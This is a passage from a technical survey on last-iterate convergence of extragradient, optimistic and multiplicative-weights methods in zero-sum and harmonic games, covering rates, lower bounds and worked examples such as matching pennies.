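They found the proof by computer. The difference between the squared residuals before and after a step is a polynomial in the coordinates of the points and gradients, and their program searched for a way to write it as a sum of squares plus terms whose sign is known. Their first certificate used an identity of degree 8 in 27 variables. Treating the normal parts of −ω at zₖ and zₖ₊₁ as separate variables reduced the degree to 2. The final proof adds seven terms to the difference. One is nonpositive by monotonicity, one by the Lipschitz condition, and five because a point minus its projection lies in the normal cone at the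 projection. The total is a sum of two squares, so the difference can't be negative.

### Last-iterate rates and the games that make them tight

The rate then follows from a classical inequality. For any equilibrium z\*,

‖zₖ₊₁ − z\*‖² ≤ ‖zₖ − z\*‖² − (1 − γ²L²)‖zₖ − z̄ₖ‖².

The distance can only fall by a limited total, so in T steps at least one trial step has length of order 1/√T. A short trial step implies a small tangent residual at the next point, and because the residual never rises again, the last point is at least as good:

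r_tan(z_T) ≤ 3‖z₀ − z\*‖ / (γ √(1 − γ²L²) √T).

For optimistic GDA, Cai and colleagues proved that r_tan(zₖ)² + ‖ω(zₖ) − ω(z̄ₖ₋₁)‖² decreases when γ < 1/(2L), though they could not show this for the residual alone. They obtained the same 1/√T rate. Both results cover all monotone games, including those with more than two players. *Tight last-iterate convergence rates for no-regret learning in multi-player games* (2020) had already proved the 1/√T rate for optimistic GDA without constraints.

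The bound is very loose for matching pennies. With γ = 0.25 and a start at p = 0.6, q = 0.5, it guarantees a gap of at most 0.39 after 100 steps of extragradient, but the true gap is below 0.00001.

But Golowich and colleagues proved in 2020 that no method in a class that includes both of these can guarantee a better power of T for all games. The formula for a single rotation shows why. If a game has a rotation of strength σ = 1/(γ√T), then after T extragradient steps the distance from equilibrium is still about 0.61 times the original distance, and the gradient is about 0.61/(γ√T) times the original distance. A larger step size γ would help, but another part of the same game may have stakes high enough to limit it.

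The bad game changes with T. For a fixed game the residual falls faster than 1/√T, as Upadhyaya, Latafat and Giselsson (2025), in *A Lyapunov analysis of Korpelevich's extragradient method with fast and flexible extensions*, proved. Their quantity,

(2/γ)(zₖ − zₖ₊₁) · (ω(zₖ) − ω(z̄ₖ)) + (‖zₖ₊₁ − z̄ₖ‖² + ‖zₖ − zₖ₊₁‖²)/γ²,

reduces to ‖ω(zₖ)‖² without constraints, never increases, and is an upper bound on several standard squared errors. Multiplied by k, it tends to zero. It contains only vectors that the method has already computed, so a program can monitor it. Upadhyaya and colleagues use this to mix extragradient steps with Newton-like ones, accepting only as much of the faster direction as lowers the quantity sufficiently.

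### Linear rates on polytopes

A matrix game is one fixed game, and for it the error eventually shrinks by a constant factor per step. The proof needs an error bound, which says that play far from equilibrium has a large residual:

r_tan(z) ≥ C · dist(z, Z\*),

where Z\* is the set of equilibria. For extragradient, the rest takes two lines. The proof of the 1/√T rate shows that the trial step has length at least γ r_tan(zₖ₊₁)/3, which is then at least γC dist(zₖ₊₁, Z\*)/3. Put into the classical inequality, this gives

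dist(zₖ₊₁, Z\*)² ≤ dist(zₖ, Z\*)² / (1 + (1 − γ²L²)γ²C²/9).

In *Linear Last-iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-point Optimization*, Wei, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved a linear rate for optimistic GDA from this condition. They write the left side as the largest first-order gain per unit of distance over all feasible moves, which equals the tangent residual. They also showed that every bilinear game on polytopes satisfies the condition for some C > 0, even if it has many equilibria. Any γ up to 1/(8L) works, and the method doesn't need to start near an equilibrium.

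Convergence can be slower when the feasible set has a curved boundary instead of flat sides. Wei and colleagues construct a bilinear game on such a set where the squared distance to equilibrium falls no faster than 1/t² after t steps. In their experiments on random 32 × 32 matrix games, where the sides are flat, the logarithm of the error eventually fell along a straight line, as the theorem predicts.

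For matching pennies, C = √2. The ratio of residual to distance is 2 when both players mix and falls to √2 at the corners, where one player is stuck at a pure strategy. With γ = 1/16, the theorem of Wei and colleagues gives a bound on the squared distance that has a constant factor of 64 and halves about every 450 steps. The squared distance itself halves about every 43 steps.

In other games the constant itself is tiny. Anagnostides and Sandholm (2024), in *Convergence of log(1/ε) for Gradient-Based Algorithms in Zero-Sum Games*, give a game with three actions per player:

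| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | ε | 0 | 0 |
| **Action 2** | 0 | 2ε | 0 |
| **Action 3** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In its only equilibrium, both players use the actions in the proportions 2 : 1 : 2ε. If player 1 always plays action 1 and player 2 always plays action 3, the duality gap is only ε, although the players are more than 1 away from the equilibrium. So C is at most of order ε. Extragradient itself is also slow on this game. For ε = 0.001, the smallest singular value along the simplex is about 0.0015, and near the equilibrium extragradient with γ = 1/2 takes about 2.5 million steps to halve the distance. Since writing ε in binary takes about log(1/ε) digits, the number of steps can be exponential in the length of the game's description. Until T is that large, the 1/√T bound is the better guarantee.

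Anagnostides and Sandholm use a version of the error bound with the duality gap on the left. When a game has one equilibrium and no ties, they bound its constant from below by a product of three quantities, along with powers of the number of actions:

- the smallest positive probability in the equilibrium, squared;
- the smallest payoff gap between used and unused actions;
- a measure of how well-conditioned the linear equations for the probabilities are.

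Each of these quantities can be small on its own, but rarely by chance. If one adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation ν to every payoff of any game with payoffs between −1 and 1, then with high probability both methods reach accuracy ε in a number of steps that is log(1/ε) times a polynomial in the number of actions and 1/ν. The argument for focusing on this case is that payoffs in a model are rarely exact. The worst cases then require coincidences among the payoffs, though a modeler might still create these by using round numbers.

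### Settling on a face

The listed quantities reflect two tasks, finding which actions the equilibrium uses and solving for their probabilities. The methods do both at once, but they finish the first after finitely many steps if there are no ties.

The jump in the tangent residual gives a quick proof that extragradient stops playing, after finitely many steps, any action that is strictly worse at the limiting equilibrium. Suppose play converges to an equilibrium at which some unused action has a loss β higher than the used ones. Close enough to the equilibrium, the difference is at least β/2. While the action has positive probability, the player could shift some of it to a used action, so the tangent residual is at least β/(2√2). But the residual never rises and goes to zero, so from some step on the action has probability exactly zero.

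Suppose player 1 in matching pennies has a third option, which is to pay 1/2 whatever player 2's coin shows. This option has probability zero at equilibrium. With γ = 0.1, each step lowers its probability by 1/30 while all three options are in use, so a starting probability of 0.08 reaches zero in three steps, and the play from then on is ordinary matching pennies.

Once the supports stop changing, the projection acts linearly on the face, and each step is a fixed linear map around the equilibrium. The singular values of the payoff matrix restricted to that face then determine the convergence rate. Two recent papers show the same pattern for regret matching, the family of methods that includes PRM+. *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (2026) shows that, near an equilibrium without ties, a single step reaches the correct face and later iterates stay there.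 *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching* (2026) derives the local rate from the non-zero singular values on the face.

With a tie, no such final phase is guaranteed. In Moon's coin game, the collector's equilibrium range starts at a heads probability of q = 1/4, where showing heads costs the payer exactly as much as the flat payment. If extragradient starts at q = 0.26 with the payer on the flat payment, neither strategy changes. If it starts at q = 0.24, heads is slightly cheaper than the flat payment, so the payer adds some. The collector responds by raising q, which makes heads more expensive again. With γ = 0.1, the payer has dropped heads after 63 steps and q stays at 0.259. Starting ten times closer to 1/4 makes the deviation ten times smaller, but it takes no fewer steps. So the support doesn't stay fixed in any neighborhood of the tied equilibrium.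 Near that equilibrium, the method switches between two linear maps, and the eigenvalues of each map alone don't determine the convergence rate.

The global theorem of Wei and colleagues still holds, because the error bound doesn't involve supports. A matrix game with only one equilibrium also can't have ties there, because every matrix game has at least one equilibrium without ties.

### When the game changes

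In a fixed game, the choice between extragradient and optimistic GDA depends mostly on computation. In repeated play, regret also matters. Optimistic GDA uses one gradient per round, evaluated at the strategies the players play, and keeps each player's regret low against any opponent. Extragradient's regret can grow linearly with the number of rounds when the opponent is adversarial.

The advantage reverses when the game alternates. Suppose the players switch every round between matching pennies and the opposite game, in which player 1 pays when the coins differ. Two fair coins are the equilibrium of both. Extragradient takes both gradients of a step from the current game, and the distance shrinks by the factor 0.981 at γ = 0.1, exactly as before. Optimistic GDA corrects its step with a gradient from the previous round, when the incentives were reversed, so the correction pushes outward.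 Over two rounds the distance grows in the long run by the larger root of

λ² − (1 + 16γ²)λ + 4γ² = 0,

which is above 1 for every positive γ. At γ = 0.1 this is a factor of 1.060 per round, and plain GDA does better with 1.020.

Feng, Fu and colleagues (2023) proved in *On the Last-iterate Convergence in Time-varying Zero-sum Games* that, without constraints, extragradient converges exponentially in every periodic game if the step size γ is below 1 over the largest singular value of the payoff matrices. They also showed that optimistic GDA diverges for every step size in a game with two alternating payoff matrices. If the payoffs instead approach a limit over time, both methods converge when the sum of the deviations from that limit is finite, and extragradient converges even without that condition.

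On simplices, projected extragradient keeps part of this guarantee. The classical inequality holds for each of the alternating games separately, so the distance to a shared equilibrium never grows. Feng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Last-iterate Convergence Separation between Extra-gradient and Optimism in Constrained Periodic Games*, proved a full separation on the simplex between the extragradient and optimistic variants that multiply probabilities instead of projecting. In a two-action game whose payoffs change sign every round, the optimistic variant with a small step size drives some probability towards zero from every starting point except the equilibrium. The extragradient variant converges whenever the alternating games share a unique fully mixed equilibrium and the step size is small enough.

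### Harmonic games

Monotonicity is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. Harmonic games have any number of players with conflicting interests, and they need not be zero-sum or monotone. A game is harmonic if there are positive weights on the players' actions such that, at every combination of actions, the weighted sum of all the cost changes from single-player deviations is zero. Equivalently, there are a weight mᵢ > 0 for each player i and a fully mixed profile z\* with

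Σᵢ mᵢ ωᵢ(z) · (zᵢ − z\*ᵢ) = 0 for every profile z,

where the subscript i marks player i's part. With equal weights, this is the identity that holds in any zero-sum game with a fully mixed equilibrium. Matching pennies in which player 2 wins and loses double is no longer zero-sum, but it is harmonic, with weights 2 for player 1 and 1 for player 2. In games with more players, the equilibria can form a non-convex set.

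In October 2026 Lazarsfeld and colleagues proved the first linear last-iterate rates for such games. Their players keep a running total of their gradients and play the strategy that minimizes the total cost plus a penalty, with either an optimistic correction or an extragradient look-ahead. A suitable measure of distance from the limit shrinks like exp(−cγ²t) for some constant c > 0 that depends on the game. The theorem requires a mild regularity condition, which always holds if each player's cost is a sum of costs from two-player interactions. It doesn't require a unique equilibrium, and it identifies which equilibrium the players reach from a given start. Without the correction or look-ahead, play in these games moves away from equilibrium at a geometric rate.

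The theorem covers penalties that keep every probability positive, such as entropy and the logarithmic barrier. It gives no rate for projected extragradient, because the penalty that leads to Euclidean projection is squared length, which is not covered. A weaker result still follows from the classical inequality, which needs only ω(z̄) · (z̄ − z\*) ≥ 0 at the trial points. In a harmonic game, this holds with equality once each player's gradient is multiplied by mᵢ. If each player uses a step size proportional to mᵢ, and the steps are small enough, the distance to z\* never grows, the trial steps shrink to zero, and every limit point of the play is a Nash equilibrium.

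## Multiplicative updates

A projected gradient step solves a small minimization problem. If g is the gradient of a player's cost, the step P(x − γg) is the strategy x′ in the simplex that minimizes

γ g · x′ + ½‖x′ − x‖².

The first term favors cheap actions and the second penalizes moving far. Multiplicative weights keeps the first term and replaces the second with relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

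KL(x′‖x) = Σᵢ x′ᵢ log(x′ᵢ/xᵢ),

which is zero if the two strategies are equal and positive otherwise.

At the minimum, the derivative γgᵢ + log(x′ᵢ/xᵢ) + 1 must be the same for every action, because otherwise shifting a little probability between two actions would lower the total. So x′ᵢ is xᵢe^(−γgᵢ) times a constant, and the constant is whatever makes the probabilities sum to 1:

x′ᵢ = xᵢ e^(−γgᵢ) / Σⱼ xⱼ e^(−γgⱼ).

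This is the multiplicative weights update (MWU), also known as Hedge. *Online Learning* (2019) calls it exponentiated gradient. It needs no Euclidean projection because rescaling gives the nearest point of the simplex in relative entropy, as *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) notes.

Suppose a player at x = (0.7, 0.28, 0.02) has payoffs (2, 2, −1), so that g = (−2, −2, 1), and takes a step of size 0.1.

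| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| **Euclidean, before projection** | 0.9 | 0.48 | −0.08 |
| **Euclidean, after projection** | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0 |
| **Multiplicative, before rescaling** | 0.855 | 0.342 | 0.018 |
| **Multiplicative, after rescaling** | 0.704 | 0.281 | 0.015 |

Because the first two actions earn the same payoff, the Euclidean step preserves the difference between their probabilities (0.42), while the multiplicative step preserves their ratio (2.5). Adding a constant c to every payoff multiplies all the weights by e^(γc), which cancels when the weights are rescaled. Exponentials are positive, so a strategy that starts in the relative interior stays there, and the method never has to test whether a point is in the interior or on a face.

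### Zeros and tiny probabilities

The drawback is that an action with probability zero stays at zero, however much it would earn. In matching pennies, both players always showing heads is a fixed point of the multiplicative rule, although the player who loses would gain by switching to tails.

A very small probability likewise stays small for many steps. Suppose an action earns 1 more than the only alternative and γ = 0.1. The multiplicative step raises the odds of the better action by a factor of e^0.1 each time, so it takes about 138 steps to go from one in a million to even odds. A projected step adds 0.05 to the probability each time and gets from exactly zero to one half in 10 steps. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (Cheung and Piliouras, 2020) shows that, for payoffs between −1 and 1, the multiplicative step takes at least on the order of log(1/p)/γ steps to recover from a probability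 p.

### Why play drifts outward

In a zero-sum game, the players' own dynamics produce these tiny probabilities. In matching pennies, let a = log(p/(1 − p)) and b = log(q/(1 − q)) be the log-odds of heads for the two players. One multiplicative step is

a′ = a − 2γ tanh(b/2),  b′ = b + 2γ tanh(a/2).

The KL divergence of the current strategies from the equilibrium is

log cosh(a/2) + log cosh(b/2).

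The gradient of the divergence is (tanh(a/2), tanh(b/2))/2, which is perpendicular to the step, so the step is tangent to a level curve. The level curves enclose convex regions, so the step ends outside the curve it started on, just as a GDA step ends outside its circle. In the limit of small steps, the divergence stays constant and play follows the replicator dynamic. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that in any zero-sum game with a fully mixed equilibrium, the divergence from it never decreases under MWU.

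The drift slows but doesn't stop. Near the equilibrium with γ = 0.1, a lap takes about 63 steps. Further out, tanh is close to ±1 most of the time and the log-odds change by at most 0.2 per step, so wider laps take more steps. By a rough calculation, the largest log-odds after t steps is about √(8γ²t). By step 10,000, a lap takes over 500 steps, and at its extremes one side of a coin has a probability of around 10⁻¹².

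Cheung and Piliouras show that something similar happens in almost all zero-sum games. They follow a set of starting points in the space of accumulated payoffs and prove that its volume grows exponentially. One consequence, which they call extremism, is that arbitrarily close to any starting point there is another from which both players eventually put nearly all their probability on one action each, even in rock-paper-scissors.

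The averages of the strategies still converge, and entropy-based updates have an advantage in games with many actions. For minimizing a convex function whose gradient entries are bounded, *Convex Optimization* (2014) gives an error bound of order √(log n / T) after T steps with n actions. The corresponding bound for Euclidean steps depends on the length of the gradient, which can grow like √n.

### The optimistic version converges

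Optimistic multiplicative weights (OMWU) uses the same correction as optimistic GDA. It replaces the current gradient gₖ with 2gₖ − gₖ₋₁:

xₖ₊₁,ᵢ ∝ xₖ,ᵢ exp(−γ(2gₖ − gₖ₋₁)ᵢ).

In *Last-Iterate Convergence* (2018), Daskalakis and Panageas first proved that the last iterate of optimistic multiplicative weights converges in matrix games, assuming a unique equilibrium and small steps. Wei, Lee and colleagues then proved a linear rate, also assuming a unique equilibrium.

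The assumption remained until June 2026, when Orabona proved in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* that OMWU converges to an equilibrium from any start in the relative interior. The theorem covers every smooth function that is convex in x and concave in y on a product of two simplices, even with ties or multiple equilibria. The step size must be below 1/(3L), where L bounds how fast the gradient changes, so matching pennies requires γ < 1/3.

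The Euclidean proof, which goes back to Popov, doesn't carry over to multiplicative steps. It shows that successive iterates get closer together, takes a limit point, and concludes that a projected step leaves that point unchanged, so it must be an equilibrium. With multiplicative steps, the same argument only shows that the actions in use at the limit point have equal costs. For an action whose probability tends to zero, the update becomes 0 = 0 in the limit, which doesn't rule out that the action is better than the ones in use. So optimistic GDA is near an equilibrium when it slows down, but OMWU may only be near a face of the simplex. Orabona's new lemma, which he found with the help of ChatGPT 5.5, shows that unused actions at a limit point are never better than the ones in use. The theorem gives no convergence rate.

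### A game with a long memory

A rate that holds for all games of a given size is impossible. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, prove this with a two-action game in which player 1 pays

| | Player 2: first action | Player 2: second action |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: first action** | 1/2 + δ | 1/2 |
| **Player 1: second action** | 0 | 1 |

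for a small δ > 0. At the only equilibrium, player 1 uses the first action with probability 1/(1 + δ) and player 2 with probability 1/(2(1 + δ)). For δ = 0.01 these are about 0.990 and 0.495.

Both players start with an even mix. Player 2 earns more from the second action and moves towards it. This raises the loss of player 1's second action, so player 1 moves towards the first. Once player 1's probability of the first action passes 1/(1 + δ), player 2's first action becomes better, but by at most δ. Player 2 therefore needs on the order of 1/(γδ) steps to return to the equilibrium mix. Meanwhile, player 1's first action has the lower loss, so the probability of the second shrinks exponentially.

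Once player 2 passes the equilibrium mix, player 1's second action becomes the better one. But its probability is so small that player 1 needs on the order of 1/(γδ) more steps to start using it noticeably. Meanwhile, player 1 still almost always plays the first action, so player 2 keeps moving further past the equilibrium mix. At the end of this stretch, the duality gap is at least a constant that doesn't depend on δ. Play then begins another, slightly smaller cycle. In the simulation for δ = 0.01, player 1's probability of playing the first action came within e⁻⁵⁰ of 1, and Cai and colleagues had to compute with 1,000 digits.

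Since δ can be arbitrarily small, no bound for OMWU that depends only on the number of steps T and the number of actions can go to zero as T grows. Optimistic GDA does have such a bound, of order 1/√T. OMWU still converges for any fixed δ.

### How much energy each step loses

Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, measure the slowdown step by step. They follow the logarithms of the weights before rescaling, and define the energy as the sum over the two players of the logarithm of the total weight. If the game has a fully mixed equilibrium, the energy differs from the KL divergence to that equilibrium only by a constant. Under plain MWU it never falls. Under OMWU with small enough steps it falls every time, by between 1/20 and 5/4 of

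γ² (Varₓ(Ay) + Varᵧ(Aᵀx)).

Here Varₓ(Ay) is the variance of player 1's cost when player 1 draws an action from x, and Varᵧ(Aᵀx) is the variance of player 2's payoff when player 2 draws an action from y. For a player who chooses between two actions with probabilities p and 1 − p, the variance is p(1 − p) times the squared payoff difference, so it is tiny near a face, where p is close to 0 or 1, even if the payoffs differ a lot.

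In matching pennies, for example, the sum of the variances is 0.64 at p = 0.9 and q = 0.5. At p = q = 0.999, the KL divergence from equilibrium is about eleven times larger, but the sum of the variances is 0.008, so the energy falls about eighty times more slowly.

The main theorem assumes a unique, fully mixed equilibrium. Let D be the KL divergence from it, w the smallest probability in the current strategies, and σ the smallest singular value of the payoff matrix along the tangent directions. Then each step gives

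Dₖ₊₁ ≤ Dₖ (1 − γ²σ²w²/20).

Lazarsfeld and colleagues also bound how small w can get, which gives a linear rate that depends only on the game and the start:

Dₖ ≤ 2D₀ exp(−(γ²σ²/20) e^(−2Λ/m) k).

Here m is the smallest equilibrium probability, and Λ is log n₁ + log n₂ when the players start with uniform strategies over n₁ and n₂ actions. This improves the bound of Wei and colleagues by a factor that is exponential in 1/m.

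Their example compares two games with two actions per player over 1,500 steps with step size γ = 0.2. Play converged much faster when both players' equilibrium strategies were (0.5, 0.5) than when both were (0.9, 0.1). The theorem doesn't cover this step size because it requires γ ≤ 1/(216‖A‖ + 36), which is about 0.002 for matching pennies. Its bound is also very loose. For m = 0.1 and even starting mixes, it guarantees that D halves only after more than 10¹⁷ steps.

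A matching lower bound shows that the exponential dependence on 1/m can't be avoided in general. But the game in this bound is chosen after the number of steps T, with m small enough for that T, and the bound covers only those T steps, so it describes a long initial phase. Near the equilibrium, w is close to m, so the one-step inequality gives a rate that depends on m² and not on e^(−1/m).

In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) find the same two phases in symmetric games, where both players have the same actions and swapping roles reverses the payment. If some equilibrium is fully mixed, even if it isn't unique, OMWU converges linearly after an initial phase. The length of that phase and the rate depend only polynomially on the smallest equilibrium probability. The proof relies on the probabilities of rarely played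 actions growing exponentially once those actions become profitable. Even a probability of e^(−1/m) therefore needs only on the order of 1/m steps to recover, up to other constants. Chen and colleagues study these games because human preferences between a language model's possible answers can be cyclic. A neural network that outputs the logarithms of weights can make a multiplicative step by adding to its outputs, whereas projecting a distribution over all possible answers is impractical.

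Whether the iterates get close to equilibrium also depends on how error is measured. Lazarsfeld and colleagues show that for every T there is a two-action game in which all of the first T iterates are far from equilibrium, both in KL divergence and in total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences in probabilities). But in every two-action game with a fully mixed equilibrium, when play starts from even mixes, at least one of the first T iterates has a duality gap of order √(log T / T) or less. A player who computes the gap at each step can keep that iterate.

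### Tight bounds on regret

The slowdown doesn't affect the averages of OMWU's strategies. *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge in Two-Player* (Tsuchiya, 2025) considers matrix games with payoffs between −1 and 1 in which both players use γ = 1/2. The two players' total regret then never exceeds 2 log(n₁n₂) + 1, so the gap of the average strategies after T steps is at most (2 log(n₁n₂) + 1)/T.

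Tsuchiya's lower bound matches the leading term exactly. It uses a game in which each player has one action that is always better than the rest, by the same amount Δ. A player with n actions who starts with the even mix plays it at step t with probability

1/(1 + (n − 1)e^(−γΔt)).

The regret is the player's total loss while this probability rises from 1/n towards 1, which is about log(n)/γ. A larger γ would make the probability rise faster, but the proof of the upper bound requires the product of the two players' step sizes to be at most 1/4.

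Players who know how many actions the opponent has can do better by choosing unequal step sizes. The bound becomes

2√(log n₁ (log n₂ + ½)) + 2√(log n₂ (log n₁ + ½)).

For 2 actions against a million, this is 14.4 instead of 30.0.

Tsuchiya also refines a 2025 construction that turns the average into the last iterate. Each player runs OMWU in the background but plays the average of all the background strategies so far. The players observe payoffs for the averages, but each can recover the payoffs for the background strategies by multiplying the observed payoffs at step t by t and subtracting the background payoffs of all earlier steps. The strategies played have a gap of order log(n₁n₂)/t at every step t, in every matrix game.

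### Looking ahead to a best response

Another remedy, forward-looking best-response multiplicative weights (FLBR-MWU), is an extragradient method with different step sizes for the trial and real steps. Each player takes a multiplicative trial step with a large step size ξ, then takes the real step from the original point with a small step size γ, using the payoffs against the opponent's trial strategy. As ξ grows, the trial strategy approaches a best response to the opponent's current strategy.

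In the game of Cai and colleagues, the look-ahead should remove both delays. When player 2 has just passed the equilibrium mix, player 1's best response is the second action. Player 2 updates against that action, where its better reply earns 1 more than the other, so it turns back at once. Likewise, when player 1 overuses the first action, player 2's best response gives player 1's second action a loss 1/2 + δ lower than its first, and player 1 turns back before the second action's probability becomes tiny. Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues (2026) tested this game in *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* and saw no slow phase, and FLBR-MWU beat optimistic GDA.

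*Forward Looking Best-Response Multiplicative Weights Update Methods for Bilinear Zero-sum Games* (2021) introduced the method and proved that it converges if the equilibrium is unique and γ is small, without giving a rate. The 2026 paper gives two, for payoffs between 0 and 1, n actions per player and even starting mixes:

- **To an approximate equilibrium.** With γ = ε/(4 log n + 6) and a large enough ξ, the gap falls to ε within O(ε⁻² log(1/ε)) steps. The constant depends on n but not on the payoffs, and the equilibrium needn't be unique.
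- **To the exact equilibrium.** If the equilibrium is unique, γ is small and γξ < 1, the gap then shrinks by a constant factor per step. The factor depends on the game.

The proof of the first result shows that, as long as the gap is above ε, each step lowers the KL divergence from any equilibrium by at least 2γ². The divergence starts at no more than 2 log n, so this phase lasts at most log(n)/γ² steps. For n = 10 and ε = 0.01, that is about 5 million steps.

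No single ξ meets the conditions of both results, since the first needs ξ to be larger than about 1/γ² and the second needs it to be below 1/γ. Fasoulakis and colleagues therefore change ξ during the run. They start with exact best responses and switch to ξ = 100 if the gap hasn't fallen for 200 steps. In rock-paper-scissors with γ = 0.1, the method got stuck at a gap of about 0.01 without the switch, but overtook optimistic GDA with it. The second theorem doesn't explain this success, because γξ was 10, above the limit of 1. On random 101 × 101 games, the method did about as well as optimistic GDA and never switched. With a fixed ξ, FLBR-MWU was somewhat slower than optimistic GDA on random games and faster on games with low-rank payoff matrices.

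FLBR-MWU loses the regret guarantee. Fasoulakis and colleagues count the trial steps as rounds of play and show that in matching pennies a player's regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds when ξ is large.

### Does fast convergence require forgetting?

Multiplicative weights depends on the past only through each action's total payoff, because the logarithm of each probability is γ times that total, plus the logarithm of the starting probability and a constant shared by all of the player's actions. One total can fall behind another without limit. Suppose a player with two actions starts with the even mix, the first action is better by 0.3 for 1,000 steps, and then the second is better by 0.3. With γ = 0.1, a multiplicative player needs 1,000 steps to get back to even odds. A projected player's probability for the second action reaches zero at step 34 and stays there until the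 payoffs switch. It then returns to even odds in 34 steps, because the projection has discarded the part of each step that went beyond the face.

Cai and colleagues call an algorithm forgetful if it discards the past quickly in this way, and they argue that fast last-iterate convergence requires forgetfulness. Their best evidence is that geometry doesn't explain the difference in speed. The optimistic method that keeps running totals and applies the Euclidean projection to them also fails to converge quickly on the slow game, as do methods based on the logarithmic barrier. Optimistic GDA applies the same projection to the current strategy instead, and it converges quickly. They see the same pattern in poker-like games, where regret matching plus is much faster in practice than the original regret matching, which keeps negative totals.

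Their theorem covers optimistic methods that use running totals and a constant step size, and they conjecture that it extends to decreasing step sizes. The theorem doesn't show that every fast method must forget past steps. Tsuchiya's averaged strategies weight all past steps equally and still have a small gap at every step.

At a face, the two geometries have nearly opposite strengths:

| | Projected steps | Multiplicative steps |
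|---|---|---|
| **Dropping a bad action** | Exactly zero after finitely many steps | Shrinks geometrically, never zero |
| **Bringing an action back** | Immediately, from zero | About log(1/p)/γ steps from probability p, never from zero |
| **Finding the equilibrium's support** | Readable from the zeros, if there are no ties | Requires a cutoff for small probabilities |
| **Effect of n on the bound for averages** | √n | √(log n) |

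Cheung and Piliouras add that OMWU's stability is specific to zero-sum games. In coordination games, where both players receive the same payoff, the correction has the opposite effect. Volumes in the space of accumulated payoffs grow exponentially under OMWU and shrink under plain MWU.

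## Entropy and barrier terms that move equilibria off the boundary

Entropy and barrier terms change the payoffs so that no equilibrium lies on a face of the simplex, whereas projected and multiplicative steps keep the original game and deal with the faces as play reaches them. Each player gets a bonus that drops steeply as any of the player's probabilities approaches zero. Every equilibrium of the changed game is then fully mixed, so the tangent-space gradient vanishes there and methods for smooth equations apply. Because the changed game differs slightly from the original, one then shrinks the bonus and solves again, starting from the previous solution.

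### Entropy and the logit path

The most common bonus is τS(x), where S(x) = −Σ xᵢ log xᵢ is the entropy of the player's strategy and τ > 0 is a weight called the temperature. Entropy is log n at the even mix over n actions and zero at a pure strategy. The bonus changes with xᵢ at rate −τ(log xᵢ + 1), which grows without limit as xᵢ goes to zero, so a player always gains by moving a little probability to an unused action. At an equilibrium, the gradient of payoff plus bonus is a multiple of **1**. If vᵢ is the payoff of action i, then vᵢ − τ log xᵢ is the same for every action, and

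xᵢ = e^(vᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(vⱼ/τ).

A profile in which every player satisfies this formula is a logit equilibrium, also called a quantal response equilibrium. Since x maximizes the payoff plus the bonus τS, switching to x′ can raise the payoff in the original game by at most τ(S(x) − S(x′)), which is at most τ log n.

Tatarenko and Etesami (2025), in *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Non-Monotone Games over the Simplex*, use a two-action game that shows the effect of temperature. Two cars meet at an intersection without signals, and each driver can go or stop. If both go, each gets −6, and if both stop, each gets 0. If only one goes, that driver gets 1 and the other −4. Against a driver who goes with probability q, going earns 1 − 7q and stopping earns −4q, so going is better by 1 − 3q. The game has two pure equilibria, in which one driver goes and the other stops, and a mixed one in which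 both go with probability 1/3. With the entropy bonus, the drivers' probabilities p and q of going satisfy

τ log(p/(1 − p)) = 1 − 3q,  τ log(q/(1 − q)) = 1 − 3p.

| Temperature τ | Symmetric solution, p = q | Other solutions, p and q or the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.478 | none |
| 1 | 0.429 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.401 | 0.851 and 0.043 |
| 0.2 | 0.369 | 0.993 and 0.00005 |
| 0.05 | 0.344 | 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ and 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
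| Original game | 1/3 | 1 and 0 |

At high temperatures there is one solution near the even mix, and at τ ≈ 0.73 two more branch off from it. Lowering the temperature gradually and following the solution traces the logit path. Gemp describes this as the most famous method that solves a sequence of modified games. Like the Lemke–Howson path, the logit path runs from an artificial starting point to an equilibrium, but through the relative interior rather than along edges.

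In this game the path from the even mix leads to the mixed equilibrium only because the drivers' payoffs are exactly symmetric. If one driver earns slightly more from going, the path bends away near τ = 0.73 and ends at the pure equilibrium in which that driver goes.

The solutions also approach their limits at very different speeds. The symmetric solution has an error of about 0.23τ. Near a pure equilibrium, the error shrinks like e^(−d/τ), where d is the payoff gap between the two actions, so a program that stores probabilities directly soon lacks the precision to represent it.

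### A loss that sampled play can estimate

Gemp and colleagues turn the search for an equilibrium into a minimization. Without entropy, their loss is

L(x) = Σₖ ηₖ ‖Πgₖ‖²,

where gₖ is the gradient of player k's payoff, Π subtracts the mean, and ηₖ is a positive weight. The term for player k is what that player would gain by a step ηₖΠgₖ along the simplex. L is zero exactly when all of each player's actions earn the same, which holds at every fully mixed equilibrium.

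The advantage of this loss is that one can estimate it from sampled play. Computing gₖ exactly means reading a whole payoff table, which is very large when there are many players. In one of the test games, four players have 66 actions each, so each player's table has about 19 million entries. Instead, one can draw an action for each opponent and look up the player's 66 payoffs against those actions, which gives a noisy gradient whose average is correct.

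Noise in a sampled gradient still averages out after subtracting the mean, which is a linear operation, but projecting onto the simplex can introduce a bias. Suppose player 1 in matching pennies plays heads with probability 0.5 and player 2 plays heads with probability 0.9. Player 2's average payoffs are (0, 0), so a projected step with the exact gradient leaves player 2's strategy unchanged. A sampled gradient is (1, −1) or (−1, 1) with equal chance. With step size 0.2, the first leads to (1.1, −0.1), which projects to (1, 0), and the second leads to (0.7, 0.3). The average probability of heads after the step is 0.85 instead of 0.9, because the projection shortens the first step but not the second. Averaging the results of more such steps doesn't remove this bias.

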